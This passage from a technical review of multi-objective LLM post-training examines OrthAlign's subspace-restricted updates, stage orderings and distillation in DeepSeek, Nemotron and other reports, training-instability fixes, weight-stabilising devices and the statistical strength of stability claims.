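Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, try to protect the first objective by restricting which changes the second stage can make. The first stage adds a matrix of changes to each of the model's parameter matrices. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into separate directions and ranks them by their effect on the layer's output. The strongest directions carry most of what the model learned about harmlessness, for example, while the weakest have almost no effect on it. The second stage then confines its updates to the weak directions:

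allowed update = U Uᵀ × proposed update

where the columns of U are the weak directions. Suppose a layer has two outputs and harmlessness training changed only the first. If helpfulness training proposes a change of (3, 4), the formula allows (0, 4), so the output that harmlessness depends on stays the same.

Making more directions available gives the second objective more room but protects the first less. OrthAlign strengthens the weak directions, checks how much this changes the model's reward on the safety data, and keeps as many directions as it can within a set tolerance. By default, at least two thirds of the original reward must remain. When Lin and colleagues fixed the number of directions instead, the rate of harmless responses fell from 93.8 per cent with 12 directions to 81.3 per cent with 26. Helpfulness hardly changed beyond 14 directions.

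The theoretical guarantee is weaker than it looks because the theorem limits how much the safety score can rise, while the developer needs a limit on how far it can fall. The theorem also assumes that the score never curves downward, but a model that has just finished safety training should be near a peak, where the score does curve downward. The same algebra would limit the fall under the opposite assumption, that the score never curves upward, provided the protected directions include the whole safety gradient.

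Lin and colleagues tested both orders on Llama-3, using SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback.

| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, harmlessness only | 90.38% | 35.90% | 63.14% |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 38.46% | 77.23% | 57.85% |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness then helpfulness | 88.07% | 71.12% | 79.59% |
| OrthAlign, helpfulness then harmlessness | 92.69% | 61.87% | 77.27% |

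They conclude that the method is robust to order because the two averages are close, but training on harmlessness last raised harmlessness by 4.6 points and lowered helpfulness by 9.3. As in the other experiments, harmlessness stayed high when it was trained first, at 88.07 per cent compared with 90.38 for DPO on harmlessness alone. Helpfulness scored only 61.87 per cent when it was trained first, compared with 77.23 for DPO on helpfulness alone.

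OrthAlign's restriction still seems useful. On another pair of datasets, adding it to DPO raised the rate of harmless responses from 71.2 to 93.8 per cent and the helpfulness win rate from 60.2 to 65.7 per cent. This is compatible with the forgetting that Bhandari and colleagues found despite perpendicular gradients, because they treated all the added parameters as one long list of numbers. An update can be perpendicular in that sense and still disturb many of the directions that the first objective uses, whereas OrthAlign keeps updates away from the strongest directions in every matrix.

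### How developers arrange their training

Developers of large models have to combine many more objectives, and they disagree about whether to do so in stages. According to *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 (2025) was trained in four stages: supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning, fine-tuning on selected outputs from the model itself, and general reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar sequence for Qwen3 and points out that R1's stages form a loop, since each one produces material for the next.

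DeepSeek later moved away from this arrangement. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) combines reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment in a single stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says this balances the areas and avoids the forgetting common in multi-stage training. Some specialisation remains, because DeepSeek first trains a separate model for each area and uses those models' outputs to train the final model. In the mixed stage, reasoning and agent prompts have rule-based rewards, while each general prompt has its own list of criteria for scoring responses.

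*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the mixed stage with on-policy distillation. The model writes a response, and at every token training moves its probabilities towards those of a specialist teacher model. With N teachers, E1 to EN, the loss is

L = w1 KL(π ‖ πE1) + … + wN KL(π ‖ πEN)

where KL is the KL divergence and DeepSeek sets the weights according to the teachers' importance. This is a weighted sum again, but of distances from teachers instead of rewards. DeepSeek says that the method avoids the losses in performance that often come with mixed reinforcement learning, the approach it had chosen for V3.2 to prevent forgetting.

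NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) defends training in stages, arguing that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, so an old behaviour can keep appearing and earning rewards, whereas in supervised training earlier examples drop out of the training data unless the developer repeats them. The argument fails if the rewards in two stages conflict sharply on similar prompts, for example if one favours short answers and the other favours detailed working. NVIDIA therefore removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts from the human-preference stage, and ordered the stages from general to specialised.

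For the next version, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved instruction-following training to the start. They had found that it made the model worse at meeting human preferences, while later preference training had a negligible effect on instruction-following. But when they included responses without step-by-step reasoning in the preference stage, instruction-following fell so far that they could not fully recover it. They conclude that the best order depends on the model, its earlier training and the tasks.

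Even with a carefully chosen order, some skills declined. Yang and colleagues therefore added a distillation stage partway through, with three earlier checkpoints as teachers. On a set of difficult user requests, distillation raised the model's score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps. Preference training from the same starting point reached 81.7 after 100 steps. These step counts don't include training the teachers.

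Several other developers combine stages and mixtures, as *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) and *GLM-5* (2026) describe.

| Report | Arrangement of reinforcement learning | Protection against forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| *The MiniMax-M2 Series* | Several stages, each with reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks in different proportions | Every stage includes all four areas |
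| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Checkable tasks together, then software engineering, then human preferences | The first stage mixes all its tasks |
| *Each Prompt Matters* | Reasoning first, then also e-commerce, tool use and general questions | The second stage keeps the medium and hard examples from the first |
| *GLM-5* | Successive stages with different objectives | A final distillation stage uses earlier checkpoints as teachers |

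MiniMax's changing proportions are close to scheduled weights. Some stages exist for practical reasons. Nemotron 3 Super, for example, has a separate software engineering stage because those responses take much longer to generate and would hold up training on shorter tasks.

These reports are weak evidence about which arrangement is best. DeepSeek and NVIDIA both used the GRPO algorithm and reached opposite conclusions about forgetting, but their models, data and stages differed. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents trained in successive stages, found that forgetting varied from task to task. The arrangement may also matter less than the data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits essentially all of its gains to better training tasks and environments, with no new training algorithm.

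Several developers have nevertheless adopted the same remedy. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the teacher in GLM-5's final stage as a memory of earlier training. Distillation can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that learning from a larger model first consistently gave better results than going directly from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning.

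### What makes a training curve smooth

Stages and adaptive weights have little to do with most of the instability that these developers describe. For V3.2, DeepSeek traced it largely to differences between the model that writes the responses and the model that learns from them. One program generates a large batch of responses, and another updates the model several times on parts of that batch. By the later updates, the model has changed and the responses are out of date. DeepSeek made four corrections:

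- Training ignores a below-average response if the model has changed too much since writing it.
- V3.2 sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Training uses the same sub-networks that produced the response.
- If the generating program excluded unlikely tokens, training excludes them too.
- A corrected formula estimates the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The last correction can make a large difference. If the reference model gives a token 100 times the probability that the current model does, the usual formula raises that token's log-probability with a strength of 99. If the model has not changed since it wrote the response, the corrected formula reduces this strength to log 100, or about 4.6.

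Distillation has similar problems. DeepSeek found that comparing the student and teacher only on the token the student chose gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable, so V4 compares their probabilities for every possible token. Yang and colleagues compare only the chosen token but raise the learning rate gradually over the first 30 steps, when the gradients are largest. In reinforcement learning, they make only one update per batch so that every response comes from the current model. A comparison of weighting methods or stage orders has to keep these settings the same, because any of them could make one training curve smoother than another.

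### Keeping moving weights steady

Adaptive weights can themselves be a source of instability, so researchers have added several devices to control them.

| Device | Used in | What it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the measurements | COVER, SPARD | The effect of one noisy batch | The weights respond late to real changes |
| KL penalty on weight changes | SPARD | A large jump in one update | Small changes add up |
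| Shrinking step sizes | The gradient-based rule of Lu and colleagues | The total movement of the weights | The weights settle too early |
| Clipping | RACO | Weights above a cap | Weights keep moving below the cap |

Suppose a moving average keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each step and takes 10 per cent from the new measurement. If the noise is independent from step to step, this cuts it by about 77 per cent. But after a real change, the average takes seven steps to get halfway to the new level, and such a delay can make cycling worse when the weight is a Lagrange multiplier.

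SPARD's KL penalty limits how much the weights change in each update, but not how much they change in total. Its step size is 3 and scores range from 0 to 5. If the weights update at every step and one objective's score rises by one point more than another's, the ratio of the first objective's weight to the second's grows by a factor of about 20. With a two-point difference, the factor is about 400.

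Shrinking the step sizes limits how far the objective weights can move in total, but it gives early measurements the most influence. If each step is half the size of the last, the first ten updates account for 99.9 per cent of the total movement. An objective that starts to deteriorate later would get almost no extra weight.

RACO's clipping protects the user's priorities but doesn't remove noise. Capping a Lagrange multiplier would stop it from growing indefinitely, but could also leave a safety constraint unenforced. SAW uses neither clipping nor a multiplier cap.

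These studies did not compare the devices on the same weighting rule. Such a comparison would need to measure the finished model as well as how the weights move.

### What the studies measured

Researchers have used very different evidence to support claims about stability.

| Method or study | What the researchers repeated or tracked | Kind of stability |
|---|---|---|
| Staged-Competence | Three training seeds | Spread across seeds |
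| Two-measure DPO curriculum | Five training seeds | Spread across seeds |
| COVER | Three training seeds, and each score's fall from its peak | Spread across seeds and smoothness |
| Plaut | Three seeds with different training tasks, and two evaluators | Retention |
| Bhandari and colleagues | One seed, with tests after each stage | Retention |
| Lin and colleagues | Changes in the model's internal representations | Retention, indirectly |
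| SAW | Four evaluations of each trained model | None of the four |
| SPARD | Variance of the rewards during training | Smoothness, indirectly |

SAW's repeated evaluations reduce only the noise from testing. SPARD's reward variance is hard to interpret because a fall could mean that the model has become more consistent or that it now gives nearly the same response every time. Lin and colleagues' plots of internal representations reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so points that overlap in a plot can still differ in important ways.

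Several training seeds are better evidence, but three or five are too few to show that a method makes results more repeatable. If results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the value measured from three runs, or 0.6 to 2.9 times the value measured from five. Staged-Competence's three seeds are therefore much better evidence for its lower average rate of harmful responses than for any reduction in variation between runs.

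An experiment would need about 18 runs of each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one has half the standard deviation of the other. This is feasible for small models. Plaut's runs took about 20 GPU-hours each, so comparing two methods would take 30 GPU-days. All the experiments in that study together used about 400 GPU-days.
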